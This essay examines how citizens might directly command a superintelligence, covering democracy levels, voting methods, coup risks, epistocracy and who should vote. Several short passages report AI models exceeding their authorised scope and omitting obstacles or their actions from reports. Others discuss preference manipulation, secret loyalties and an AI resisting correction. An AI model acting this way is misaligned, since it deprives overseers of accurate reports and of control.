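# Direct popular and deliberative command of a superintelligence

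## What it would mean for citizens to command a superintelligence

A superintelligence is an AI system far more capable than the best humans in nearly every field. Nobody has built one. Under popular command, citizens, rather than officials or owners, would decide the orders that such a system carries out. *Governance of superintelligence* (2023), by three leaders of OpenAI, called it conceivable that within ten years AI systems would exceed expert skill in most domains and do as much productive work as one of today's largest corporations. Whoever directs such a system holds a great deal of power, and popular command would give that power to the public.

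For citizens to command a superintelligence, it must be obedient, meaning that it carries out its recognised commander's orders as the commander meant them and pursues no aims of its own. Current systems are not yet obedient in this sense. In September 2026 OpenAI scrapped the release of its model GPT-6.1 Astra because, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model release over safety concerns*, it did not reliably stay within the scope its users had authorised and did not always accurately disclose what it had done.

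Even perfect obedience does not settle whom a superintelligence obeys, or what it should do when an order doesn't cover the situation. It also removes a safeguard that democracies rarely notice they have. Civil servants who receive a foolish instruction can object, ask what the minister meant, or delay. An obedient superintelligence would do these things only if its commanders had asked it to beforehand, so it would carry out voters' mistakes that civil servants now catch or soften.

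### Consultation, limits and orders

People who call for "democratic AI" may have any of three powers in mind, and the differences between them are large.

The weakest form is consultation, in which citizens give their views and somebody else decides what to do with them. A company could consult a million users through a survey and then change nothing.

A public might instead set limits or values in advance, which the system follows no matter who is using it. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) shows how this can work in practice. The Model Spec is the company's rulebook for how its models should behave, and it ranks instructions by authority. No user or developer can override the hard rules at the top, so a user who asks for help with a bomb should get a refusal. Users can change the defaults lower down. The model normally avoids abuse, for example, but a user who asks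 for a mocking "roast" should generally get one. OpenAI's staff currently write both kinds of rule, but an electorate could conceivably write them.

The strongest power is to give orders. An order is a public decision that the system must carry out, and a standing order stays in force until the public changes it. Some rules, such as "never help anyone build a bioweapon", could count as either a limit or an order, but the two powers differ in who picks the goals. A public that can only set limits cannot make the system cure a disease or build a city, because a system that does nothing breaks no prohibition. Whoever controls the system can then choose any goal the limits allow.

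By this test, OpenAI's 2023 statement asked for limits. OpenAI wrote that people around the world should democratically decide the "bounds and defaults" of AI systems, and that individual users should have a lot of control within those wide bounds. Citizens would set the bounds together but give orders only as individual users. OpenAI also admitted that it did not yet know how to design a mechanism for deciding even the bounds.

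### The Democracy Levels Framework

The public can hold more or less power over a decision, and Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2024) proposed a scale for how much in *Democratic AI is Possible*. The scale was inspired by the levels of automation for self-driving cars, where control passes step by step from the driver to the vehicle. It starts with a "unilateral authority", such as a company or a regulator, that can decide matters in its domain without anyone else's approval. Each level hands one more role to a democratic process, which can be an election, an assembly or some other procedure that treats participants as equals at an essential stage. The paper illustrates the levels with rules on how far AI systems may go in persuading people.

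| Level | What the democratic process does | Rules on AI persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| L0 | Nothing | The authority writes the rules alone |
| L1 | Informs | The process yields recommendations, which the authority interprets as it likes |
| L2 | Specifies | The process yields finished rules, which take effect unless the authority amends or vetoes them by a procedure fixed beforehand |
| L3 | Binds | The rules take effect and the authority has no veto, unless they prove infeasible |
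| L4 | Initiates | A binding process starts automatically when a set condition arises |
| L5 | Governs itself | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such processes run |

Popular command begins at L3. L4 matters more than it may seem to, because an authority that promises to obey every vote but also decides whether to hold one gives up little power. The scale measures how much power is transferred, but not which subjects that power covers. An L5 process with authority over only a chatbot's tone of voice would leave citizens in command of almost nothing, so scope matters as well as level. Ovadya and colleagues also warn that moving up the scale can bind everyone to a bad decision if participants are uninformed or unrepresentative, or if the process is easy to manipulate.

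Most real cases are at the bottom of the scale. Ovadya and colleagues place both Meta's Community Forums, which gather a representative sample of the public to discuss AI, and Anthropic's exercise in drafting a constitution for its model from public input at L1. The rulings of Meta's Oversight Board on individual posts bind the company and so count as L4, while its advice on general policy counts only as L1. But Meta did not design the Board to represent the public, so its rulings show that a company can permanently give up a power without giving it to citizens.

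OpenAI's record since 2023 fits the pattern. Three days after the statement on superintelligence, OpenAI's *Democratic inputs to AI* (2023) announced ten grants of $100,000. Each team was to try out a democratic process on at least 500 people, and the company said it did not intend the results to be binding, "at least for now". OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) describes a larger exercise, in which about 1,000 people in 19 countries each reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and ranked four possible answers to each. On average, their rankings agreed about 80 percent of the time with those of an AI model applying the Model Spec, and the disagreements clustered around political speech, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. Researchers used the disagreements to propose changes to the Model Spec. OpenAI's internal review then adopted some, deferred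 others, and set others aside on grounds of principle or feasibility, which makes the process L1 by the definitions of Ovadya and colleagues. As of March 2026, according to the company's account of the Model Spec, anyone at OpenAI could propose a change, and a broad group from across the company approved the final text.

In November 2026 the newsletter Obsolete attacked such arrangements, arguing that the use of public input is "entirely up to the companies". It added that the companies ask people how they would adjust the technology but never whether it should exist. Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, had insisted that he wants legitimate democratic processes to govern AI. In an interview earlier that year, which the newsletter quotes, he had suggested that representative governments might have some input into the rules for his company's models, but said he would not do this today because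 legislatures are so slow.

The newsletter is plainly right on the narrow point, since that is what L1 means. Its wider complaint has some academic support. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (Bachmann, Boehmer and colleagues, 2026) lists the stages of AI development at which a public could decide something. The first is whether to build the system for a given use at all, and the later ones include the choice of training data, labels, architecture and objectives. A small number of people now make most of these choices. An electorate that took command of a finished superintelligence would inherit all of them, including whatever its makers had taught it about what counts as obeying.

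### The main forms

In a referendum, the whole electorate (everyone entitled to take part in giving orders) votes on a question, and the side with more votes usually wins. It is the simplest form to understand and check, but it works only for questions that fit on a ballot paper.

In liquid democracy, each person either votes directly or passes the vote to someone else, who may pass it on again. The human who finally casts these votes is called a delegate and may hold anywhere from two votes to millions.

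An AI proxy is an AI system that votes or negotiates for one citizen, based on what the citizen has told it or what it has inferred. It could deal with thousands of questions a day, which no voter could. Researchers are already exploring the components. *Democracy in the Era of Artificial Intelligence* (Pournaras, Majumdar and colleagues, 2026) introduces work on AI that fills in people's incomplete preferences and helps them delegate votes based on similarity.

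Software can combine people's opinions without a ballot question. People write what they think or rank examples, and the software condenses their responses into one statement or set of rules. In 2025, OpenAI tested a version in which a model searched for patterns of disagreement and drafted changes to the Model Spec.

A citizens' assembly is a group of people chosen by lottery, usually balanced to mirror the population. Its members hear evidence, deliberate, and make a decision or recommendation. Ovadya and colleagues draw mainly on this tradition, partly because assemblies can work in jurisdictions of any size and in places without good systems for identifying voters.

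Nothing stops a society from mixing these. An assembly could draft a question, for instance, and a referendum could answer it.

### One order, from the electorate to the act

Suppose citizens want to tell the superintelligence to end malaria, a disease spread by mosquitoes, within ten years. This looks like one of the least controversial orders they could give, since most of the people malaria kills are young children in Africa.

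Someone has to decide who votes. If only the country that hosts the system votes, people with no experience of a mosquito-borne disease will make decisions about it for the villages it affects. If everyone on Earth can vote, there is no worldwide voter register to work from. OpenAI faced a smaller version of this problem in 2025, when its participants had to be able to read English, which the company listed as one source of bias.

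The agenda-setter decides which questions go to a vote, in what words and in what order. "Should the system end malaria within ten years?" would win almost anywhere, because it leaves out the method and the trade-offs. The same voters may split evenly if asked whether the system should release mosquitoes with a gene drive, an engineered stretch of DNA that spreads itself through a wild population. In OpenAI's exercise, the company chose the prompts beforehand and acknowledged that its choice shaped the feedback.

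Voters then have to form an opinion, but few know how a gene drive works or what losing a mosquito species would do to the animals that eat it. The best-informed adviser available is the superintelligence, and an adviser that good could persuade them to want whatever is easiest to deliver, without lying to them or disobeying them. That would be preference shaping, which means changing what people want rather than finding out what they want or doing it.

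Many people will skip the briefing and delegate their votes. If they delegate to other people, as in liquid democracy, a few famous doctors might end up with enough votes to choose the method by themselves. Giving each person an AI proxy would avoid that concentration of votes, but a proxy could misjudge the views of the person it votes for. It might infer from a woman's interest in cheap medicine that she would accept gene drives, when she has a religious objection to them, and she may never find out how it voted.

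The rule for combining votes into one decision can matter as much as the votes themselves. Suppose 40 percent of voters prefer gene drives, 35 percent mass vaccination, and 25 percent bed nets and drugs, and everyone outside the first group ranks gene drives last. A rule that counts only first choices selects gene drives, the option that 60 percent of voters like least. With the same votes, a rule that eliminates the option with the fewest first choices and transfers its votes to each voter's next choice selects vaccination, 60 to 40. The tally can also be forged, and a machine that obeys the official tally will obey a forged one. Someone who can check how each person voted can corrupt the result by buying or coercing votes, without altering the tally.

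The winning plan might include compulsory treatment for every resident of an infected district, approved by 80 percent of voters, hardly any of whom live there. The system would carry out the plan unless a rule overrode the voters' order, as hard rules override users' requests in the Model Spec. Somebody would have to write that rule, and it wouldn't protect the residents if the same majority could repeal it immediately.

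The surviving order still needs a definite meaning. Ending malaria could mean no more deaths, no more human infections, or no more parasites anywhere. Someone must also decide whether the system may enter a country whose government refuses, and how much money it may spend in the tenth year to avoid missing the deadline. A more intelligent system would not settle these questions, because they are about what people value. OpenAI's staff make the same point when they explain why capable models still need written rules. If officials fill the gaps, they hold the real power and the vote moves back towards L1. OpenAI's researchers had to do this kind of interpretation in 2025, when they turned participants' rankings of answers into general rules. They did not ask the participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

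Over ten years, a new vaccine, a war, or a change in their own views could also give citizens reason to amend a standing order. They can do so only if they know how the work is going, so they need reports that include the setbacks. An obedient system would supply these on request. Today's models are less dependable. *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes OpenAI's own assessment that a later model was more likely than GPT-6 Astra to omit known obstacles when reporting its work.

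Some acts are irreversible, meaning that no later vote can undo their effects. Releasing a gene drive may well be one. If voters change their minds in the fourth year, they can order the system to stop breeding the mosquitoes, but the ones it released in the second year will have kept spreading the gene on their own.

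## The arguments for and against giving the command to the public

Popular command can go wrong at every step from the electorate to the superintelligence's action, so its supporters have to explain why it would be better than command by officials, owners or experts. Some argue that it would prevent a coup, and others that people are entitled to a share in any power they live under. There is also an old mathematical argument that large groups make better decisions than small ones.

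### Protection from a coup

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled coups*, warn that a small group could use advanced AI to seize power, even in an established democracy. The likeliest plotters, according to the summary of *AI-enabled coups*, are heads of state, military officials and the leaders of AI projects. Applied to an obedient superintelligence, the argument runs as follows:

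1. Even dictators depend on other people. Armies need soldiers, and governments need civil servants.
2. These people can refuse to take part, and a coup fails if enough of them do.
3. A superintelligence could do their work, and an obedient one would not refuse.
4. Anyone who commanded it alone could therefore take power without other people's cooperation.
5. So no small group should command it, and the safest course is to spread the command across the whole public.

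The reasoning is persuasive up to the last step, unless rival AI systems are strong enough to resist. The last step is weaker because there are ways to keep a small group from taking sole command without holding public votes. Davidson and colleagues recommend that AI projects enforce rules against misuse, audit their systems for secret loyalties, and share them with several stakeholders. They also want governments to buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. A country could go further and require the president, the speaker of the legislature and the military chiefs to approve every dangerous order.

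Popular command has one advantage over command by a handful of officials, which is that half an electorate can't conspire in secret. This helps only if nobody can forge the result of a vote, for example because each voter approves orders with a private cryptographic key.

Even an honest vote would not fully replace the check that soldiers provide. A soldier can refuse an order that most citizens support, such as one to fire on an unpopular minority, while an obedient superintelligence would carry it out.

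In October 2026 the essayist Scott Alexander suggested making military AI loyal to democracy itself rather than to any person or group, so that it would refuse a president's order to carry out a coup, as soldiers might. He also considered requiring a majority of voters to approve every military order, but he doubted that anyone would implement this. He admitted that the loyalty proposal would hand the last safeguard of government to AI. He thought societies already rely on soldiers' beliefs in much the same way, though the handover to AI would be more final.

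At least one company, Anthropic, has written down something similar. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) describes the values Anthropic wants its model Claude to have, and the company uses the document in training. *Corporations Constituting Intelligence*, an article in the California Law Review, quotes a passage saying that Claude should refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks, just as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. The passage is evidence of what the company intends, but only testing could show whether a model would refuse.

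Someone also has to decide what counts as illegitimate, and an article in Lawfare raises the question of where the power to give such a document constitutional authority comes from. Suppose a majority votes to postpone an election during a war. The system would overrule the electorate if it refused, but it might help to end democracy if it complied. A system loyal to democracy would judge some of the public's orders before carrying them out, so it would not be fully under popular command. If its makers had defined democracy badly, it might resist an order to correct the definition.

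Alexander's boldest proposal is that people would let a fully aligned AI arrange the world as it saw fit. In reply, Teslo (2026) asks in *Handing over humanity* how anyone could establish that an AI was benevolent. AI soldiers raise the same question, since one with a secret loyalty could appear to support democracy until the day of the coup. Popular command has a similar problem, because voters would have to trust that the system really obeyed them.

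### Equal standing

Many people would object to living under the owner of a superintelligence even if that owner were kind and competent and would remain so, because no one person should direct a power that reshapes everyone's life. People are moral equals, so none of them has a natural right to rule the rest. If one person rules anyway, the others become subordinates, however well they live. The public should therefore share in directing the superintelligence.

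Lazar and Pascal (2023) make a similar argument in *AGI and Democracy* about artificial general intelligence (AGI), by which they mean a system that can match or beat the median human at any cognitive task. They write that in a democracy all should "stand as equals and govern together". The political philosopher Philip Pettit gives a related reason. Rost (2026) explains in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that Pettit thinks people are unfree whenever someone has an unchecked capacity to interfere in their lives, even if that person never uses it.

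Lazar and Pascal add that people may govern "through our representatives", which weakens the argument as a case for direct popular command. An elected parliament that commanded the superintelligence could respect everyone's equal standing. To show that citizens must give the orders themselves, a supporter would need another premise, such as the coup argument's claim that representatives with an obedient superintelligence would no longer need the voters.

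Alexander doubts that people need to direct the state at all. He regards it as a service provider, and thinks machines should collect the rubbish if they can do it better than people. By the same reasoning, machines could take over legislation. But nobody could replace the only superintelligence if it legislated badly, the way a household can usually replace a bad rubbish collector.

A version of the argument in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (Steingrüber and Baum, 2025) depends on whether people can go elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat because its rules forbid it. Whoever wrote the rules may have coerced the user, but only if the user has no easy way to buy meat without the assistant. Similarly, a shop that sells only vegan food doesn't coerce its customers as long as they can go to another shop.

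To justify democratic control on these grounds, Steingrüber and Baum argue, its supporters must show that:

- an AI system's rules really can coerce people;
- this coercion would be unjustified without a democratic decision;
- a democratic decision would justify it;
- rule by experts could neither prevent nor justify it.

Steingrüber and Baum, writing about the rules of AI systems in general, suggest that people could escape coercion if they could choose among systems with different values. They would not have that choice if one superintelligence acted on a whole society. A villager could not opt out of the mosquitoes it released next door, for example. The first requirement is therefore easier to meet for a superintelligence than for an AI shopping assistant.

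It is harder to show that a vote would justify the coercion. Every vote needs rules about who takes part and how much each vote counts, and some people may reasonably reject those rules. A second vote to approve the rules would need rules of its own. Steingrüber and Baum call this the bootstrapping problem. They also worry that everyone affected might agree on very little, perhaps too little to guide the system. Majority voting would produce more instructions, but it would impose them on the minority.

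Experts might also be able to justify their choices without a vote. One method for acting under moral uncertainty, "maximise expected choiceworthiness", scores each action under several moral theories and weights the scores by how likely each theory is to be true. Suppose experts give a 30 percent chance to a theory on which buying meat scores −100, and a 70 percent chance to one on which it scores +10. The total is −30 + 7 = −23, so the assistant should refuse to buy meat, even though the experts think buying it is probably fine. But whoever picks the percentages and scores determines the result, and a user who rejects those numbers still has no say.

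### Better decisions

Another argument for popular command is that it would work better. People may know what is good for them better than experts do, and experts may have biases that harm groups they don't belong to. Steingrüber and Baum accept this as plausible but note that supporters must also explain why people sometimes seem to vote against their own interests.

The mathematical version comes from the French thinker Condorcet, who published his jury theorem in 1785. An odd number of voters, n, choose between two options, one of which is correct. Each voter is right with probability p, independently of the others. To find the probability that the majority is right, add up the chances of every result in which more than half of the voters are right:

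P = Σ C(n, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(n − k), for k from (n + 1)/2 to n

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k voters out of n. As the electorate grows, P approaches 1 if p is above one half and 0 if p is below one half.

| Voters | Each is right 55% of the time, independently | Each is right 45% of the time, independently | All follow one source that is right 80% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55% | 45% | 80% |
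| 101 | about 84% | about 16% | 80% |
| 1,001 | over 99.9% | under 0.1% | 80% |

The first column of results supports large electorates. If each voter is even slightly more likely to be right than wrong, the majority of a large electorate is almost certain to be right. The other two columns show how easily this result fails. If a common misconception makes each voter slightly more likely to be wrong than right, a large electorate is almost certain to be wrong. If everyone follows the same source, adding voters doesn't improve accuracy, because they all make the same mistakes.

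This can happen even if only some voters follow the source. Suppose 200 of the 1,001 voters copy it and the other 801 judge for themselves, each with a 55 percent chance of being right. When the source is wrong, the majority is right only if at least 501 of those 801 voters are right, and on average only about 441 will be. The majority will therefore almost always be wrong when the source is, which makes the electorate wrong about 20 percent of the time. A superintelligence that millions of people consult could easily become such a source.

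If the superintelligence were wrong only once in a million questions, voters would do very well to copy its answers. But their votes would then add nothing to those answers, and the theorem would give no reason to hold a vote.

Steingrüber and Baum point out that real voters almost never meet the theorem's assumptions, although mathematicians have proved versions with weaker ones. They add that supporters of expert rule can also use the theorem. If eleven independent experts are each right 70 percent of the time, their majority is right about 92 percent of the time, which is more often than the majority of 101 voters who are each right 55 percent of the time.

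The theorem also applies only to questions that have a correct answer, such as whether a gene drive would wipe out a mosquito species. There may be no correct answer to whether ending malaria is worth losing the species, and people who favour democracy because nobody can be sure of the moral truth can't easily assume that there is one. So the theorem supports popular votes mainly on questions of fact, where a superintelligence would need voters least.

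### Rule by the knowledgeable

Supporters of epistocracy, or rule by the knowledgeable, argue that people who know far more than the average voter should give the orders, because bad orders kill people. The philosopher Jason Brennan argues that voters' incompetence justifies restricting who takes part in politics. Rost notes that a superintelligence would be the extreme case of his argument, since it would know more than any human expert.

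Some people in the AI industry reportedly accept that extreme. *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026) cites unnamed sources who describe a common view inside Anthropic that humanity should cede some decisions to superintelligent systems. Proponents of this view argue that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than people, keeping humans in control becomes irrational or even unethical. They compare ceding these decisions to giving up driving when self-driving cars become safer.

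Anthropic's Dario Amodei called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI. In a post reproduced in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, he wrote that autocrats have always promised faster and better decisions, and that legitimacy matters more even if they can deliver them. He thinks the same argument applies "word for word" to government by AI. He distinguished this from using AI for a particular job, such as driving a car or designing a drug. Popular command depends on that distinction, since voters would choose the goal and leave most of the work to the machine.

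The philosopher David Estlund gives the general reply to epistocracy, which is that knowing best does not entitle someone to rule. He calls the mistake the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know which operation a patient needs, but the patient can still refuse it. The reply is strong when people risk only their own lives. It is harder to defend when a majority of voters rejects a vaccine and other people's children die, so an advocate of popular command has to accept that legitimate decisions will sometimes lead to deaths.

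An expert ruler could try to win people's consent by explaining its decisions. The philosopher John Rawls held that political power is legitimate only if its exercise rests on principles that all reasonable citizens could accept, which requires reasons they can follow. Rost distinguishes two ways to fall short of this:

- **Opacity.** People cannot see the reasoning. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts reoffending, although its developer kept the method secret. The court required warnings about the program's limits, and the program could inform sentences but not determine them.
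- **Incomprehensibility.** People can see every step and still not understand it. Better tools might cure opacity, but they cannot make a human mind follow reasoning that is beyond it.

Joseph Raz's theory of authority is one possible way around the problem. Raz thought an authority can be legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. People don't need to understand its reasoning if they can check its record. Rost replies that a superintelligence might change the world so much that nobody could tell what would have happened without it, and that it could influence the statistics people used to judge it. An obedient system would not manipulate the statistics on its own initiative, but it might still be the only one able to tell whether they measured the right thing.

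Rost is writing about a superintelligence that holds authority over people, but the same difficulty arises when the public commands one. If voters approve a malaria plan they cannot understand, their consent means little. Their consent to the goal, the limits and the result means more, because they can understand a ban on compulsory treatment and count how many children still die. Steingrüber and Baum likewise conclude that experts or the public alone may not be enough, and they favour combining the two, with safeguards against AI monopolies.

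### Consent to building

A vote on how to use a superintelligence comes after somebody has decided to build it. Lazar and Pascal think the public should make that decision too, by giving a "democratic greenlight" before development goes ahead. They argue that AGI would transform everyone's life and that its arrival is a choice, since societies have shown with human cloning that they can slow or stop a technology. A few people at a few companies are now making that choice, and when they invite public input, they still decide which subjects are open to it.

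Popular command would give the public control over those subjects, but it would come too late for people who never wanted the machine to exist, since they would get a vote only on what to do with it.

One reply is that nobody can stop AI from sidelining people anyway. Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, describes this attitude in OpenAI's *The Silent Consensus*, an essay that gives his own views. He imagines companies whose AI does almost everything better than people, so that competition pushes human managers aside without anyone choosing that outcome. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports him saying that people in the industry share this expectation because they think it is inevitable, not because they agree it is good. He urged his audience to reject it. If he is right about the industry, its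 consensus is a prediction, so it can't substitute for the public's consent.

A better reply from defenders of popular command is that many people live under constitutions adopted before they were born, and may accept them partly because they can amend them. An electorate that could shut the superintelligence down might accept it for a similar reason. But this would not undo the risk its makers took with everyone's lives while building it, and shutting it down might be little use if another country had built its own.

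The Future of Life Institute's *Statement on Superintelligence*, from October 2025, calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers will do it safely and controllably, and until there is "strong public buy-in". Because both conditions have to hold, the public could keep the ban in place but could not lift it without that scientific consensus. Rost puts the number of signatories at over 133,000. One of them, the computer scientist Stuart Russell, left out the public condition when he said in Castanet's *Prince Harry, Meghan join call for ban on development of AI 'superintelligence'* that the statement was not a ban in the usual sense, but simply a proposal to require adequate safety measures.

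The Institute's polling suggests that the public condition was not close to being met. According to Futurism's *Hundreds of Power Players, From Steve Wozniak to Steve Bannon, Just Signed*, about 64 percent of Americans thought nobody should build superintelligence until its makers could prove it safe or controllable, and only 5 percent favoured fast, unregulated development of advanced AI. The Institute was campaigning for a ban, so its questions deserve some caution. The result also leaves open how many of the 64 percent would agree to building it after such proof.

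Governments had not adopted the ban a year later. In November 2026 the congresswoman Yassamin Ansari was still urging Congress to outlaw superintelligence, as Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* reports. Any government that did adopt the ban would have to decide what "strong public buy-in" means, because the Statement doesn't specify how much support is needed or whose. A poll of Americans, a referendum in the country that hosts the system and a vote of everyone on Earth could produce different results.

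## Who gets a vote

The bootstrapping problem that Steingrüber and Baum describe starts with the electorate, because nobody can hold a vote on who may vote without first deciding who takes part. The political scientist Frederick Whelan named this the boundary problem in 1983. *The boundary problem in democratic theory* (Song, 2012) reports his conclusion that democratic theory cannot solve it, since democracy is a method for groups that already exist. In 1970, the political scientist Robert Dahl had complained that the great philosophers of democracy almost totally neglected the question.

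The economist Joseph Schumpeter thought every people could define itself however it liked. Dahl replied that, by this standard, Britain was arguably a democracy by the end of the eighteenth century, when only one adult in twenty could vote. Song concludes that democracy rests on values, above all equality, as well as on procedure. These values can help people judge an electorate, even though no vote can create the first electorate.

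Anyone left out of the first electorate is likely to stay out. In a chapter of *Subjection, Interaction, Power, and Domination* (Fung and Gray, 2024), the philosopher Robert Goodin recalls that middle-class Britons who won the vote in the nineteenth century were in no hurry to extend it to others. Those still without the vote could strike or riot, but strikes and riots would have little effect on an electorate with an obedient superintelligence.

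### One order, four electorates

Suppose a hot country of 50 million people has an obedient superintelligence and wants to order it to cool the planet by spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere. The country has 40 million adults, and the world has 6 billion adults. The numbers and opinions here are invented.

| Adults | Number | In favour |
|---|---|---|
| Citizens living in the country | 36 million | 52% |
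| Foreigners living there, mostly from monsoon countries | 4 million | 25% |
| People abroad who could lose the rain their crops need | 1.5 billion | 20% |
| People abroad whom the cooling would protect from deadly heat | 960 million | 90% |
| Everyone else | 3.5 billion | 60% |

The same people, with the same opinions, pass the order under two principles and reject it under two others:

| Who votes | Electorate | In favour | Result |
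|---|---|---|---|
| Citizens | 36 million | 52.0% | Passes |
| Everyone living under the country's laws | 40 million | 49.3% | Fails |
| Everyone whose food, water or safety is at stake | 2.5 billion | 47.3% | Fails |
| Everyone the order could possibly affect | 6 billion | 54.7% | Passes |

Restricting the vote to citizens is practical, since the register already exists. Goodin thinks it once had a principled basis too. Neighbours usually dealt with one another more often and more deeply than with strangers, so it made sense for them to decide things together. He argues that this no longer holds now that states and companies affect people on other continents, and a machine that can cool the planet would further weaken the case for a citizens-only vote. Citizenship also leaves out people who have lived in a country for decades and includes emigrants who may never return.

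Under the all-subjected principle, everyone who has to obey a decision gets a say in it. A government that can force people to obey might come to dominate them, and a vote gives them some protection. Miller (2020), in *Reconceiving the democratic boundary problem*, finds this principle more plausible than giving a vote to everyone with an interest at stake. In the example, the principle adds the 4 million foreign residents, whose votes turn a narrow victory into a narrow defeat.

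The principle's reach depends on what "subject" means. Goodin points out that states claim the right to prosecute foreigners for counterfeiting their currency or planning terrorism anywhere in the world, so many foreigners are subject to their laws. Miller answers that few people abroad know about such laws, and that subjection should count only if it shapes a person's life. Even by Miller's standard, the electorate here would not stay small if the country also told its superintelligence to stop anyone from interfering with the spraying, because it would then be coercing farmers abroad whose livelihoods depended on interfering.

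The all-affected principle gives a say to everyone whose interests a decision affects. *The All Affected Interests Principle* (Warren, 2017) links it to an old Latin maxim that everyone must approve what touches everyone. The principle explains why parliaments were wrong to make laws about women without letting them vote, and why a country should not build a nuclear power station on its neighbour's border without asking. But cooling the planet would affect everybody at least slightly, so the principle needs a threshold. The third row of results counts only people with something basic at stake.

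Miller objects that having an interest in a decision doesn't always entitle someone to help make it. Job candidates have a strong interest in who gets the job, but they are entitled only to fair consideration, not to a place on the selection committee. He also warns that a vote may not help the people who receive it. In the worldwide referendum, 80 percent of the people who could lose their rain vote against the order, and it passes anyway.

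The principle can also be circular. Suppose spraying over the northern hemisphere would dry out one group of countries, and spraying over the southern hemisphere would dry out another. Nobody knows which group the decision affects until the voters have chosen a hemisphere, but their choice depends on which group votes. Goodin's *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007) proposes including everyone whom any outcome might affect. Song quotes a later version that covers "any possible question that might possibly appear on any possible ballot", which would let virtually everyone in the world vote on everything.

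Hultin Rosenberg (2020), in *The All-Affected Principle Reconsidered*, proposes a narrower test that includes only people affected by the foreseeable results of decisions a state has the legal authority and the capacity to take. A small state can't do much to people on the other side of the world, so its electorate stays fairly small. A superintelligence would remove that limit on the state's capacity, and only the limits on its legal authority would then exclude most of the world from the vote.

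Arash Abizadeh gives another argument for a worldwide electorate. In *On the Demos and Its Kin*, he argues that nothing that existed before politics, such as a national culture, can determine who "the people" are, so the people are in principle unbounded. Song describes how he applies this to borders, arguing that a state coerces the foreigners it keeps out and therefore owes them, as well as its citizens, a say in its border rules. This is a good reason to make every electorate justify its boundaries to outsiders, but it doesn't show that the best way to do so is to put everyone in a single electorate.

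### Objections to a worldwide electorate

Song thinks a worldwide electorate would damage the equality that justifies democracy. The citizens in the example would have 0.6 percent of the votes on what their own machine does. She argues that voters in such a large electorate would feel ineffective, find it harder to inform themselves, and have too little solidarity with one another to listen or give way.

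The evidence on country size and democracy is mixed. Song reports that turnout is highest in very small countries such as Malta, but she also cites a statistical study by Andrew Rose that found larger countries more democratic on some common measures. She distrusts those measures, one of which rates Switzerland as fully democratic about a century before its women could vote. None of these studies covers an electorate of billions.

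She also cites Kant's warning that a world state would become a tyranny. One electorate commanding one superintelligence would be close to a world state.

Choosing a new electorate for each order would avoid giving everyone a vote on everything, but Song expects that people would then spend most of their effort fighting over who may vote. A superintelligence could forecast whom an order affects far better than a court could. Somebody would still have to decide how much harm entitles a person to vote, and if the superintelligence drew up the list of voters, it would be helping to choose who commands it.

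Foreigners could instead speak without voting. Song discusses Miller's suggestion that their representatives could put their case to the legislature before it decides. She objects that if being coerced by a state entitles people to a say, everyone the state coerces should at least have an equal say in what kind of voice they get.

Miller's broader proposal is to treat three things as changeable: the constituency (who votes), the domain (where and to whom decisions apply) and the scope (which subjects they cover). If a country's decisions affect people outside its borders, it can add voters or stop making those decisions. *Defining the demos* (Saunders, 2012) similarly puts the limits of what a group may do ahead of the question of who decides.

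For most orders, a vote by the country's residents seems better than a worldwide vote. They could direct the superintelligence's work on their schools and hospitals, while a rule would forbid them to alter the whole planet's climate on their own. But forbidding the spraying also decides the matter against the 960 million people the spraying would protect from heat. Orders with unavoidable worldwide effects therefore still need some joint decision, perhaps by treaty.

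### Weighted votes

A worldwide electorate could give more votes to people with more at stake. Harry Brighouse and Marc Fleurbaey, whom Song discusses, think people should have power over a decision in proportion to their stake in it.

In the example, suppose each of the 2.5 billion people with something basic at stake gets w votes and everyone else gets one. Among those 2.5 billion, about 1,184 million favour the order and 1,316 million oppose it. Among the rest, 2,100 million favour it and 1,400 million oppose it. The order passes if

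1,184w + 2,100 > 1,316w + 1,400

which is true when w is below about 5.3. The order passes if the people with most at stake get five votes each and fails if they get six. Whoever sets the weights decides the result, and no measurement can show that five is fairer than six.

Song also notes that weighting votes by stakes could shift a lot of power abroad. If an American trade decision affected the basic interests of many Latin Americans but only minor interests of most Americans, Latin Americans would have more say in it than Americans.

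### People and animals who cannot vote

The all-affected principle covers many beings that could never cast a ballot. Saunders thinks this reveals a mistake in the principle, because democracy is a way for people to act together, so only agents can have a vote. Many beings with interests are not agents, and they would need some other kind of protection.

Children will live with the spraying for longer than anyone who votes on it. A lower voting age would include some of them, and parents could vote for the rest. But parents may use those votes for what they want themselves. Suppose 9 million of the country's children are citizens, and their parents cast these extra votes 60 to 40 against the order. The order then fails by 22.68 million to 22.32 million, although most adult citizens support it.

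Arrhenius, in *The Boundary Problem in Democratic Theory*, mentions that proxies could represent future generations, and treats this as a separate boundary problem. A country could appoint trustees as these proxies. If 130 million people are born each year, the next century will add 13 billion, more than twice the number of adults now alive. Trustees would win every referendum if they had one vote for each of these people, but would rarely affect the result if they had only a token share. The deeper objection is that future people cannot correct or dismiss their trustees. Trustees who could only delay an order, or demand a public answer to their objections, would do less damage if they misjudged what future people would want.

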